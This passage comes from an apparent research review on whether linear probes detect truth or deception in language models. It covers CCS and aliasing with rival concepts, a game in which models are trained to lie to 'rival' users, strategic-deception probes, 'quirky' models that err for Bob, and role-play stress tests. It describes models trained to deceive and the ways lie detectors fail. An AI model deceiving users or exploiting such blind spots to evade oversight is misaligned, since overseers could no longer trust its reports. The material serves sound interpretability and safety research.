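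Role-play is a hard test of both accuracy and uniformity. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to separate correct from incorrect answers, especially when both came from the same character. This same-character comparison is more informative because a probe cannot succeed just by recognising which character the model is playing.

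*Use* requires the representation to guide the output as a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein cite the interventions of Marks and Tegmark as a relevant test, but a verdict of TRUE or FALSE is only one of the things a belief should affect. They imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend the newspaper. The correct result of such a shift depends on the context, because an honest system and a deceptive one would use the same belief differently. Grammar is easier to test. If researchers change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are".

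The evidence that the model uses the direction is strongest when it explicitly judges simple statements, and much weaker when it chooses an answer. Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards apply only to beliefs at one time. They leave open how stable beliefs should be within a conversation, so the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues observed do not automatically count against the model having beliefs. A change would be reasonable if the conversation supplied evidence, but harder to interpret as a change of belief if the conversation only gave the model a new role.

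*Did you lie* concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, because the detectors did poorly on models trained to lie. Only a detector that read the models' written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs.

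## Truth or the expected answer: what the labels single out

The sentence "The city of Paris is in France" is true. Most people also believe it, it is a likely piece of text, and a model would probably write something like it if asked where Paris is. If every training example labelled "true" has all these properties and every example labelled "false" lacks them, a probe can separate the examples perfectly by detecting any one of them.

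Let y be an example's label (1 for true, 0 for false), and let c be a rival concept that also assigns 1 or 0 to each example. Only examples where c ≠ y are evidence against c. If c = y on the whole training set, training on c produces the same probe as training on truth. Truth and c are then aliased, and the data cannot be used to tell which of them the probe measures. A rival that agrees with the labels on 99% of the examples is almost as hard to exclude, because a probe that tracked it perfectly would be 99% accurate.

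Held-out examples from the same dataset can't show whether a probe detects truth or a rival property that matches the truth labels, because the two agree there too. Transfer to a new dataset can rule out only rivals that disagree with truth in that dataset. A probe that transfers from number comparisons to Spanish translations cannot simply be detecting which number is larger, but it could still be detecting what most people believe.

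### Four rivals

The table lists four rivals, each with a case in which the rival property is present but the statement is false.

| Rival concept | Case that would separate it from truth |
|---|---|
| Commonly believed | "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon." |
| Probable as text | "The city of Paris is not in France." |
| What the prompt asks for | An instruction to answer incorrectly, followed by "Paris is in Egypt." |
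| What the model is about to say | A trivia question that the model is about to get wrong |

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because all their statements are simple and uncontroversial. Including popular misconceptions would separate truth from what most people believe, but not from what educated people believe, which is another notion they list and leave aside.

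*Probable as text.* The negated statements of Marks and Tegmark already separate this rival from truth.

A probe might detect what the prompt asks for, or what the model is about to say, instead of truth. These two usually coincide because models usually follow instructions, but they differ when a model disobeys or makes a mistake. Marks and Tegmark apply their probes to plain statements with no instruction. For a lie detector, however, these two possibilities are the most important to rule out, because a probe that only detects what the model is about to say would report a lie as true.

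### A game with an ally and a rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone*, a 2026 preprint by Dylan Jayabahu, uses a small game in which truth and the expected answer match in one condition and are opposites in the other. The system prompt contains a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user then asks for the bit and claims to be either an ally or a rival. The model should give an ally the correct bit and a rival the opposite one.

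The model answers with one letter, using a code in the prompt that changes on every trial. If L stands for 0 and K for 1, two matching trials look like this:

| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Prescribed letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | K |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | L |

Because the code is random, a probe cannot succeed just by detecting a particular output letter. The probes are logistic regressions on the activation at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer.

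Suppose that we train a probe for the secret bit on ally trials only. On these trials the prescribed answer equals the bit, so a probe for the prescribed answer would have the same labels, the same training and the same scores. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, and swapping the labels turns every correctly ordered pair into an incorrectly ordered one. Therefore

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the bit

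For example, take four rival trials with bits 1, 1, 0 and 0 and scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9. Only one of the four pairs is in the right order for the bit (0.4 above 0.3), so the AUROC for the bit is 0.25. The other three are in the right order for the prescribed answer, so the AUROC for that answer is 0.75. We would expect an AUROC of 0.25 for the bit from a moderately good probe for the prescribed answer, but a researcher could conclude from it that the model hides the truth.

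Jayabahu points out that the problem has the same form as negation. Let τ be +1 if the bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and let r be +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. The prescribed answer is τr, as τp was the truth of a sentence without its "not". Let t_A be a direction for the prescribed answer. If an activation contains τ t_G + τr t_A, a difference of means on ally trials gives t_G + t_A. By the calculation for negated statements, this probe inverts on rival trials whenever t_A is longer than t_G. If the difference of means is taken over equal numbers of ally and rival trials, t_A cancels.

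### Which probes inverted

Jayabahu trained several models to play the game by rewarding the right answer for each role, and gave others only an instruction to deceive rivals. For each model, he compared a probe trained on ally trials with one trained on both ally and rival trials. The last two columns give the final-layer AUROC for the secret bit on held-out rival trials.

| Model | False answers to rivals (%) | Trained on allies only | Trained on both |
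|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6 | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7 | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7 | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, constant answer to rivals | 46.5 | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, constant answer to rivals | 53.5 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

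In the first five rows, the ally-trained probe ranks nearly every rival trial backwards, but the bit can still be read perfectly from the same activations. An AUROC near zero is therefore not evidence that a model has lost or hidden the information.

The last two rows show that aliasing doesn't always lead to an inversion. Each of these models had not learned to deceive and gave every rival the same value, which was wrong about half the time because the secret bits were balanced. The prescribed answer was still the opposite of the bit, yet the ally-trained probes mostly ranked the trials by the bit. The probes must also have detected something besides what the model was about to say, since that never varied and would have given an AUROC of about 0.5.

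The last layers may contain both the bit and the answer the model is preparing, and an ally-trained probe may use a mixture of the two. This would explain the results for both groups, since the probe would invert when the prepared answer reverses for rivals and outweighs the bit. The instructed Gemma model complicates this explanation. A probe that detected exactly the answers the model gave would have had an AUROC of about 1 − 0.797 = 0.20, but the actual value was 0.015. The probe might have tracked how strongly the model leaned towards an answer, or what the instruction prescribed. Deciding between these would require scoring the same probe against both labels on the trials where the model disobeyed.

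The model's behaviour does not reliably predict an inversion either. Ranking the models by their rate of false answers, or by their uncertainty about their answers, does not reproduce their ranking by AUROC. The closest Jayabahu came to a rule is that the ally-trained AUROC at the final layer was 0.056 or less in every model that gave truthful answers to at least 98% of allies and false answers to at least 99% of rivals.

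The inversion also depends on the layer. In the inverting models whose layers Jayabahu plotted, the ally-trained probe was perfect on rival trials at some earlier layer. In one Gemma run, its AUROC was still intact at layer 16, fell to 0.354 by layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27, and was zero from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. Alex Mallen and colleagues saw a milder version of this in 2024, in models fine-tuned to err for one character. This pattern is a reason to probe the middle layers, where most researchers already look for truth directions. The last layers at the last prompt token are a poor place to test whether a model still represents the truth.

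### One fixed probe or a new probe each time

Jayabahu compared several prompts both by training a new probe for each and by applying one fixed probe to all of them. He used Llama-3.1-8B and a simpler version of the game in which the model answers with the digit itself. He wrote 15 versions of the instruction about rivals. The mildest tells the model to consider whether revealing the value is wise, and the strictest tells it to lie on every request. He took one version as the reference and trained a probe on its ally trials.

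The reference probe, applied unchanged to the other 14 versions, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials. New probes trained on each version's ally trials had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on the same rival trials. The gap was largest with the strictest instruction, where the reference probe scored 0.986 and the new probe 0.080. Both probes classified that version's held-out ally trials with 100% accuracy, so the usual check would not have revealed the difference.

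The model's weights were the same throughout, and the fixed probe could still read the bit along the old direction. Many directions separate the ally trials, and the new probe's low score therefore depends on which one training happened to find. The model's behaviour doesn't explain the score, because two instructions under which it lied to 80.3% and 80.5% of rivals gave new probes with AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080.

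A fixed probe can also fail when the task changes. Jayabahu applied a direction trained on both roles in the original game to a version in which the model had to work out the bit. The direction's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while newly trained probes reached 1.000. A low score from a fixed probe may therefore mean only that the information has moved to another direction.

### How far the game carries over

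The probes compared in the table differ in the amount of training data as well as the roles they were trained on. Probes trained on both roles saw about 700 examples, and ally-trained probes saw only about 350. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. But a shortage of data would normally push an AUROC towards 0.5, so it is unlikely to explain the AUROC of 0.006.

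A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the successful probes may be detecting a copy of the input that the model carries forward rather than a judgement about what is true. The version with the inferred bit was meant to test this by giving two quantities and a rule, such as "The overflow bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q, otherwise 0." In an instructed Gemma model, a probe trained on both roles stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. A probe trained on two wordings of the task scored 0.93 to 0.98 on two others from layer 28 onwards.

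These results make simple copying unlikely for the inferred bit. But Jayabahu failed in three attempts to train a model to deceive reliably on this task, so the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 exists only for a stated bit and a one-letter answer.

There is also little evidence that the model uses the direction. When Jayabahu added the truth direction from both-role training to the activations of the rewarded Gemma model, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In an instructed model, the ally-trained direction changed the answers more, although it was much worse at indicating the bit.

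### Instructions to deceive

Researchers who want to detect deception often tell a model to be honest in half of the examples and dishonest in the other half, then train a probe to distinguish the halves. The examples are therefore labeled by whether the prompt asked for a lie, although the researchers want to detect whether the model is lying.

Jayabahu worked out how often the two agree. Let h be the rate at which the model lies when told to be honest, and d the rate at which it lies when told to deceive. Under the honest instruction, the labels agree when the model tells the truth. Under the dishonest one, they agree when it lies. With equal halves, the overall rate of agreement is

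γ = ½[(1 − h) + d]

If the model obeys every instruction, γ = 1 and the two concepts are perfectly aliased. For Llama-3.1-8B in the game, h was 0.118 and d was 0.688, which gives γ = 0.785. The model disobeyed in the other 21.5% of cases, and those cases would allow a test of which concept a probe has learned.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues produced the best-known results of this type in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). After the honest or dishonest instruction, they inserted a true scientific fact as the model's reply, rather than letting the model write its own, and trained logistic regression on the activations over that reply. Because every reply in the training data is true, the labels cannot have singled out falsehood.

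*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that the probes nevertheless reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. The probes could be detecting an intention to deceive, or whether deception is a theme of the prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the probe depends partly on whether the scenario is related to deception, not only on whether the reply is deceptive. Jayabahu built a probe the same way in his game, using inserted replies that stated no value, so the data contained no lies. That probe still distinguished the two instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.989.

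Xianxuan Long and colleagues studied the same contrast with the model's own answers in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to label statements "True" or "False" under three prompts. One told the model to be honest, one was neutral, and one told it to be dishonest and assess the statement incorrectly. Under the dishonest prompt, only 10% of the Llama model's answers to affirmative statements were correct, so it mostly complied.

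Long and colleagues trained separate probes for each prompt to predict the answer that the prompt called for. At layer 16 of the Llama model, the TTPD probe's accuracy averaged over their test datasets was 83% under the honest prompt, 86% under the neutral one and 79% under the deceptive one. They conclude that the factual information remains when the model is instructed to lie, and that later layers switch the answer.

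This may well be right, but the accuracies cannot establish it. Under the deceptive prompt, the label is 1 − truth. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), logistic regression can fit the reversed labels equally accurately by changing the signs of θ and b. A probe for "the answer I was told to give" is therefore also a probe for truth with the sign reversed. Its accuracy would be equally high if the activations contained only the truth or only the planned lie. Applying the probe from the honest prompt, unchanged, to the deceptive one would distinguish these cases. The probe would be following truth if it still ranked true statements above false ones, and the answer the model was told to give if the ranking reversed.

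Long and colleagues also compared the prompts with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features. The honest and neutral prompts produced almost the same features at every layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. In the Llama model, the features under the deceptive prompt diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, and a few features were active almost exclusively under either the honest or the deceptive prompt. But every deceptive prompt contains the word "dishonest", so such a feature may represent the instruction rather than the falsehood of the answer. The result still shows that the instruction leaves a strong trace in the activations, which a carelessly trained probe could use.

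### Stress tests with role-play

The role-play data from von Klinski and colleagues can be used to compare probes trained on different data. In the original data, a model answers each question correctly as a helpful assistant and incorrectly as a character such as a flat-earther. For the same-character comparison, they placed both answers after the character's prompt. A probe for truth should still rank the correct answer higher, while a probe for what the prompt asks for, or for what the model would naturally say there, should rank the character's answer higher.

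They added three tests that each oppose truth to one rival:

- *Likelihood.* The model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points. By the last question, the wrong answer is the more probable reply in every pair.
- *Persona belief.* The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her.
- *Compliance.* The prompt requires an answer in square brackets to "What is 7+6?" The candidates are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. Other items require parentheses, so the type of bracket doesn't give away the answer.

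The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for the most informative of the earlier probes and for a new one that von Klinski and colleagues propose.

| Training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
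| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Honest or dishonest instruction, true facts (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with or without a motive to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Honest or deceptive instruction, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
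| Statements plus forced-opposite questions (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first three probes hardly change when both answers follow the same character prompt. In their training data, true and false replies also follow the same prompts, so the prompt could not help the probe predict the label. The next three were trained on data in which the prompt does help, and all of them get worse. Two fall below an AUROC of 0.5, which means they tend to rank the character's falsehood above the truth. The plain-text probe is weak under both conditions because of where its score is read. Reading the score at the token that ends the reply, instead of at the last token of the statement, raises its AUROC to about 0.90.

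The tests for likelihood and compliance fit the same pattern. Both probes trained on plain statements pass the likelihood test, and their training data contains negated statements, where the more probable text is often false. But the data contains no examples where truth and obedience conflict, and on the compliance test both probes score the obedient wrong answer higher almost every time. Training on truth labels did not make the probes track truth in a situation the data never covered.

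Von Klinski and colleagues then changed the training data to separate truth from the expected answer. They added questions with an instruction such as "No matter the question, always answer with No." The model sees "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" with either answer, and "Yes" is labeled "true" even though it violates the instruction. The new probe passes all the tests in the table. Its training data also covers one more topic than that of the older statement probes, but a version trained without this topic does equally well, so the improvement comes from the added question format.

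The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, since the training data targeted these two alternatives to truth. The character test is stronger evidence because the probe was not trained on role-play. The probe did worst on characters from fictional worlds. On Gemma 3 27B, its AUROC for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was only 0.693 when both answers followed the same prompt. The paper suggests that the model's facts about such worlds are deeply entangled with its facts about the real one.

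The ranking of the older probes varies between models. On Gemma 4 31B, the score of the probe trained on statements presented as chat replies fell from 0.672 to 0.215 when both answers followed the character's prompt, although the prompt plays no role in its training data. On the same model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three rival tests but 0.171 on the characters. There must be further rivals that nobody has identified.

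The dataset from Von Klinski and colleagues still does not separate truth from what the assistant would normally say, because it includes only questions that the default assistant answers correctly. This is intentional, since they define a lie as a departure from the assistant's usual belief. Success on their data is therefore not evidence that a probe would detect when that belief is mistaken.

### Claims that people used to believe

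Popular misconceptions could show whether a probe tracks truth or common belief, and beliefs from the past can similarly show whether it tracks truth or a character's beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play figures such as Darwin and Aristotle. They compared false statements the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. A probe that tracked only truth would score both kinds about equally.

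The probes were trained on true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark. Sturgeon and colleagues scaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Further training of Llama 3.3 70B on a character's answers made it adopt the role almost completely, but raised the score of statements the character believed by only 0.05. By this measure, the probe scores still mostly reflected the truth after the model's answers had changed.

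The character's beliefs still had some effect. For all 15 characters, both prompting and training lowered the scores of the rejected falsehoods more than those of the accepted ones. After training, the accepted falsehoods averaged 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements that people of the time also accepted. Training had added only 0.05, so most of that 0.43 was probably there beforehand. Such a probe may therefore score a claim as partly true if many people once believed it, perhaps because the claim occurs often in the model's training text. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

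The scores moved further with training that causes emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. Falsehoods that deny or endorse historical atrocities scored 0.28 higher on the probe than before this training. When challenged, the models also defended such claims more than half the time, compared with 14% for models trained on a character's answers, so the change in score came with a change in behaviour that went beyond a single answer.

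These results are more favourable to truth probes than those of von Klinski and colleagues, and the set-up may explain part of the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's message and read the activation at its last token. The model was not producing the statement, so what it was about to say and whether it was obeying its prompt could interfere less with the probe.

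### What labels can exclude and consistency cannot

CCS excludes features that a statement shares with its negation, such as topic. On such pairs it also excludes the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, which labels on affirmative statements alone do not exclude, so labels are not better than CCS in every respect.

But all four rival properties can flip between a statement and its negation, as truth does. People who believe a statement reject its negation, and a prompt that calls for the answer "1" does not call for "0". In the ally game, both the secret bit and the prescribed answer satisfy the consistency requirement on the pair "The bit is 1" and "The bit is 0", whether the user is an ally or a rival. Adding more unlabelled pairs would not change that, which is consistent with Farquhar and colleagues' proof that any yes-no property can minimise the CCS losses. But a label on a single trial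 with a rival user contradicts the prescribed answer.

Labels can rule out a property that competes with truth only if someone has thought of that property, can write examples in which it differs from truth, and knows the correct labels for them. The expectation-inverted data of Ying and colleagues labelled false statements "honest", so the labels singled out something other than literal truth. Jayabahu notes that labelled lies may be unavailable for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

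Labels cannot single out truth over the beliefs of whoever wrote them. Truth and those beliefs differ only where the labeller is mistaken, and in those cases the label matches the belief.

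## Whether success with labels answers the problem without labels

Researchers used labels to find the kind of direction that Burns and colleagues had hoped to find without them. One can read this success as support for the idea behind CCS, or as a way around the method's main difficulty.

The vindication argument runs as follows:

1. The latent-knowledge picture predicted a linear truth feature that many tasks share.
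2. Labelled probes find such a feature.
3. If the feature exists and CCS often missed it, the fault lay in how CCS searched.

Therefore the picture is right, and only the search procedure was weak.

The sidestep argument reaches a different conclusion:

1. The aim was to read answers that people cannot check.
2. A labelled probe needs answers that people can check.
3. Labels on such answers do not separate truth from what people believe.

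Therefore the original problem is untouched.

The vindication and sidestep arguments mostly concern different claims. The vindication argument relies on evidence that models encode truth linearly and in the same form across many contexts. The sidestep argument concerns the claims that a search can single out truth without labels, and that it can do so even where nobody knows the answer.

### What the picture predicted

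Burns and colleagues assumed the linear feature rather than predicting it, and listed this assumption among the limitations of their method. CCS needs a direction that a labelled probe could find, so the model must be able to evaluate a statement and must actually do so. They said it was unclear when these conditions hold. The same assumption is part of rival accounts. A model that represented only what people would call true would also have a linear feature shared across tasks, because people are mostly right about cities and simple sums. Collin Burns guessed that the truth-like features in 2022 models corresponded roughly to what a person would say.

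Still, the assumption could have been wrong. Before the experiments, Burns was unsure whether anyone could classify statements better than chance from unlabelled activations. If labelled probes had never worked outside their training data, CCS would have had no general direction to find. Their success rules out one way the assumption could be wrong, but it doesn't show whether the direction tracks truth or human opinion.

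The premise that labelled probes find a shared feature also needs restricting, because probes trained on factual statements transfer poorly to sycophantic lies and to many of a model's own mistakes. A defender of the premise can answer part of this objection with the condition that Burns and colleagues set. If a model doesn't recognise its mistake, it has no latent knowledge of the right answer, so missing it is not a failure of the probe. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* makes the related point that a label may not match the model's own classification. For example, a map shows that the city of Bissau is not in Congo, but it doesn't show how the model classifies that statement.

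This defence does not cover sycophantic lies, because the model answers differently when the user isn't pressing for a particular answer. The premise is well supported for short factual statements in capable models, but much less so for truth in general.

### Whether only the search was weak

CCS could miss truth because training fails to minimise its loss, or because the loss favours something else. The vindication argument depends on the first explanation, and CCS's dependence on its random starting point is some evidence for it. Schouten and Bloem removed this dependence by turning the search into an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution. Their method also gives each candidate direction an eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues indicate how well a dataset isolates a single feature.

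But an exact solution is only as good as the criterion it satisfies. Laurito and colleagues show with a short calculation what the CCS criterion favours. Let X and Y be the projections of a pair's two centred activations on some direction. Both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

In Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y), the first two terms are large when the projections X and Y lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term is positive when X and Y tend to have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. If X is always 1 or −1 and Y is its opposite, the variance is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If Y always equals X, it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. A direction that satisfies CCS therefore tends to be one along which the pairs differ a lot, whatever the difference means. A better optimiser would find the most prominent contrast more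 reliably, but that contrast could still be something other than truth.

Fabien Roger's 2023 experiments support the same diagnosis. He repeated the CCS experiments on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. Some of his results favour CCS. One probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate probes, and CCS beat random directions, though not by a huge margin. On a single dataset, CCS also tended to find roughly the same direction from different starting points.

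Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, making each new direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy on UnifiedQA fell from 92% to 91% at the second direction and declined only slightly over 20 rounds. Sums of these directions often work too. Including or leaving out each of the 20 gives 2²⁰ (about a million) candidates, so choosing one takes 20 bits. Burns had expected to need between one and three bits, and thought even ten would make little difference.

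Roger also found that removing the difference between the class means reduced both CCS and labelled probes to about 50% accuracy. Readers of his analysis pointed out that this drop may result from geometry rather than from truth lying along one direction, because a single removal can disable several features. Suppose true activations average (1, 1) and false ones average (−1, −1). The perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) each separate the two classes on average. Removing the component along (1, 1) moves both averages to (0, 0), so neither direction separates them any longer.

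The probes' losses were also worse than their accuracy suggested. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every text has a consistency loss of (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² = 0.04 and a confidence loss of 0.4² = 0.16, for a total of 0.2. On test data, the CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this constant guess but still classified well. They often gave both texts of a pair a high score, or both a low one, and answered correctly because the difference between the scores had the right sign. Their accuracy therefore did not come from satisfying the consistency requirement on new questions. Roger still considered the research direction promising, but thought that people had read too much into the original results.

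Farquhar and colleagues were more pessimistic. Five of them polled themselves and put more than 95% probability on CCS being unlikely to help directly in implementing alignment strategies, and 70% on the same conclusion for consistency-based unsupervised methods in general. These figures are five critics' judgements of practical usefulness, not measurements of how often such methods find truth.

Their main reason is that a capable model can also represent what other agents know. A simulated agent could be nearly identical to the model, rather than an ignorant human, and differ only on the question at issue. The beliefs of both would then pass almost any consistency test. The group had less direct evidence for this than they wanted. They built a set of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping that CCS would recover those beliefs, but the resulting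 probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. Most of the group were still 90% to 95% confident in the hypothesis, and one was 75% confident.

The vindication argument therefore fails at its last step. Success with labels is compatible with a correct account of what models encode. But CCS had trouble because its criterion didn't single out truth, and finding truth with labels doesn't fix that criterion.

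### From checkable training data to uncheckable questions

The sidestep argument starts from a correct account of why Burns and colleagues wanted to avoid labels. They argued that training a model to imitate or please people can teach it to write falsehoods, and that larger models will not solve this because the fault lies in the training objective. A model might even learn to lie about its own bad behaviour to get a better rating, and relying on the people it is deceiving to say what is true would be risky.

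This aim is arguably too narrow, because many useful lie detectors would work on facts that somebody could check, given enough time. Farquhar et al. accept that supervision is probably feasible in many ordinary cases and is a good place to start. Labelled probes are therefore valuable, but they don't solve the cases that motivated CCS.

Labelled probes need checkable answers only during training, so a researcher can train a probe on easy questions and then apply it to hard ones. This works only if the probe extrapolates in the intended way, which Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment to measure in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*.

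### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" describes 12 sets of yes-no questions and eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, that were fine-tuned on each set separately. The models were trained to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice, and to follow a rule that produces systematic and somewhat plausible errors if it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 37 + 15 = 62 and rejects 37 + 15 = 52, which Alice accepts. In another task, Bob judges whether a review is positive by looking for words from a list of positive words.

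In the main experiments, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes to predict Alice's answers, without using any Bob prompts. They then tested whether the probes still gave the correct answer when the model was about to give Bob's. In the hardest version, they trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The measure of difficulty depended on the task. For example, they used the size of the smaller number in a sum, or a city's population as a proxy for how well known it was.

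They measured success by the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts. The floor is how well a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts predicts the truth. On hard questions, the ceiling averaged 0.87 and the floor averaged 0.53. The best probe reached 0.79, so it recovered (0.79 − 0.53)/(0.87 − 0.53), or about three quarters, of the gap. When it didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89% of the gap.

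| Probe | Training questions | Share of gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones, labelled | 0.75 |
| Mean difference on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones, labelled | 0.72 |
| Mean difference | Alice's easy ones, labelled | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy ones, labelled | 0.68 |
| LDA | Alice's easy ones, labelled | 0.60 |
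| CCS | Alice's easy ones, labels only for the sign | 0.54 |
| PCA on pair differences | Alice's easy ones, labels only for the sign | 0.54 |
| PCA on pair differences | All questions, labels only for the sign | 0.36 |
| CCS | All questions, labels only for the sign | 0.15 |

The averages combine very different results across tasks. The best probe recovered 92% of the gap on film and product reviews but only 40% on a set of science questions. On two tasks the models hardly learned Bob's errors, so the floor was close to the ceiling and the measure means little there.

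Probes on the middle layers were the most reliable. They usually gave the correct answer regardless of the model's output, whereas probes on later layers sometimes matched the output instead. Mallen and colleagues turned this into a rule for choosing a layer without using Bob's data. The rule picks the earliest layer where the probe's AUROC, on questions like its training questions, exceeds chance by at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best AUROC is 0.90, the cut-off is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.88.

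Later layers still encoded the truth, however. A probe trained on the correct answers in Bob's own contexts reached an AUROC of 0.862 at the final layer, almost the same as the 0.867 in Alice's. *The Truth Was Never Gone* notes that this matches the success of its own probes trained on both allies and rivals.

The last two rows of the table show that both unsupervised methods did much worse when they used all the data. This counts against the unsupervised approach, because the main attraction of CCS is that it can train on questions nobody can label. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods benefit from a bias towards features that do not depend on context, and not directly from being unsupervised. CCS and PCA rarely switched to following the output, and their performance on training-like questions predicted their performance on Bob's questions well. Probes trained with labels did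 better on average, but their performance was less predictable.

CCS also performed much worse when the wording varied. With ten or more question templates instead of one, the share it recovered on Mistral 7B fell from 0.67 to −0.01, while logistic regression's rose from 0.63 to 0.70. Ending every text with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised CCS's share to 0.52.

### What the experiment tests

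In Alice's contexts, the correct answer matches the answer the model is about to give, so the labels can't separate the two. Even so, the probes in the middle layers mostly learned to track the correct answer. This is evidence against a strong version of the sidestep argument, in which labels that fail to separate two concepts are useless for finding the intended one. The concept a probe finds also depends on which concepts are easy to read from the model's activations. But CCS also relied on the intended concept happening to be easy to read, and this can fail, as it did in the later layers.

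The experiment is weaker evidence about whether a probe has learned truth or human belief. Alice's labels contradict Bob's addition rule on easy sums as well as hard ones, so they rule out the possibility that the probe learned Bob's rule. A human simulator is harder to rule out because people are right about the easy questions. To reproduce that situation, researchers would need a character who makes errors only on hard questions, and would have to train the probe on that character's answers to easy ones.

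Mallen and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training probes on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts and testing them in Alice's. These probes did not follow the model's output either, which suggests that the activations encode something like Bob's answer even when the model answers correctly. If so, the labels determine which of the two encoded answers a probe learns to predict, and a probe trained on labels with Bob's errors would reproduce them.

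Sturgeon and colleagues provide more encouraging evidence that models represent truth and belief separately. In their role-play study, they trained a probe to separate falsehoods that people of a past era accepted from falsehoods that those people rejected. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's. Ying and colleagues showed that a low cosine is weak evidence of separate features, but this result at least gives no sign that "widely believed at the time" and "true" are one direction. The comparison is possible only because people have since discovered which of those beliefs were false.

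Another limitation is that Bob's errors are not attempts to hide anything. Nothing in the training rewarded a model for deceiving a probe or a person, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites earlier studies in which rewards for deception made probes less reliable. The fine-tuning also changed the models only slightly, by training a small set of added weights, but this matters little because full fine-tuning lowered the average share recovered only from 0.56 to 0.53.

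Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without determining the right answers. They recorded the probe scores from all layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged any question whose pattern of scores was unusual by comparison. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It worked less well on tasks where the models behaved almost the same for Bob as for Alice, so it probably wasn't just detecting the name.

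### Why checkable questions are a proxy

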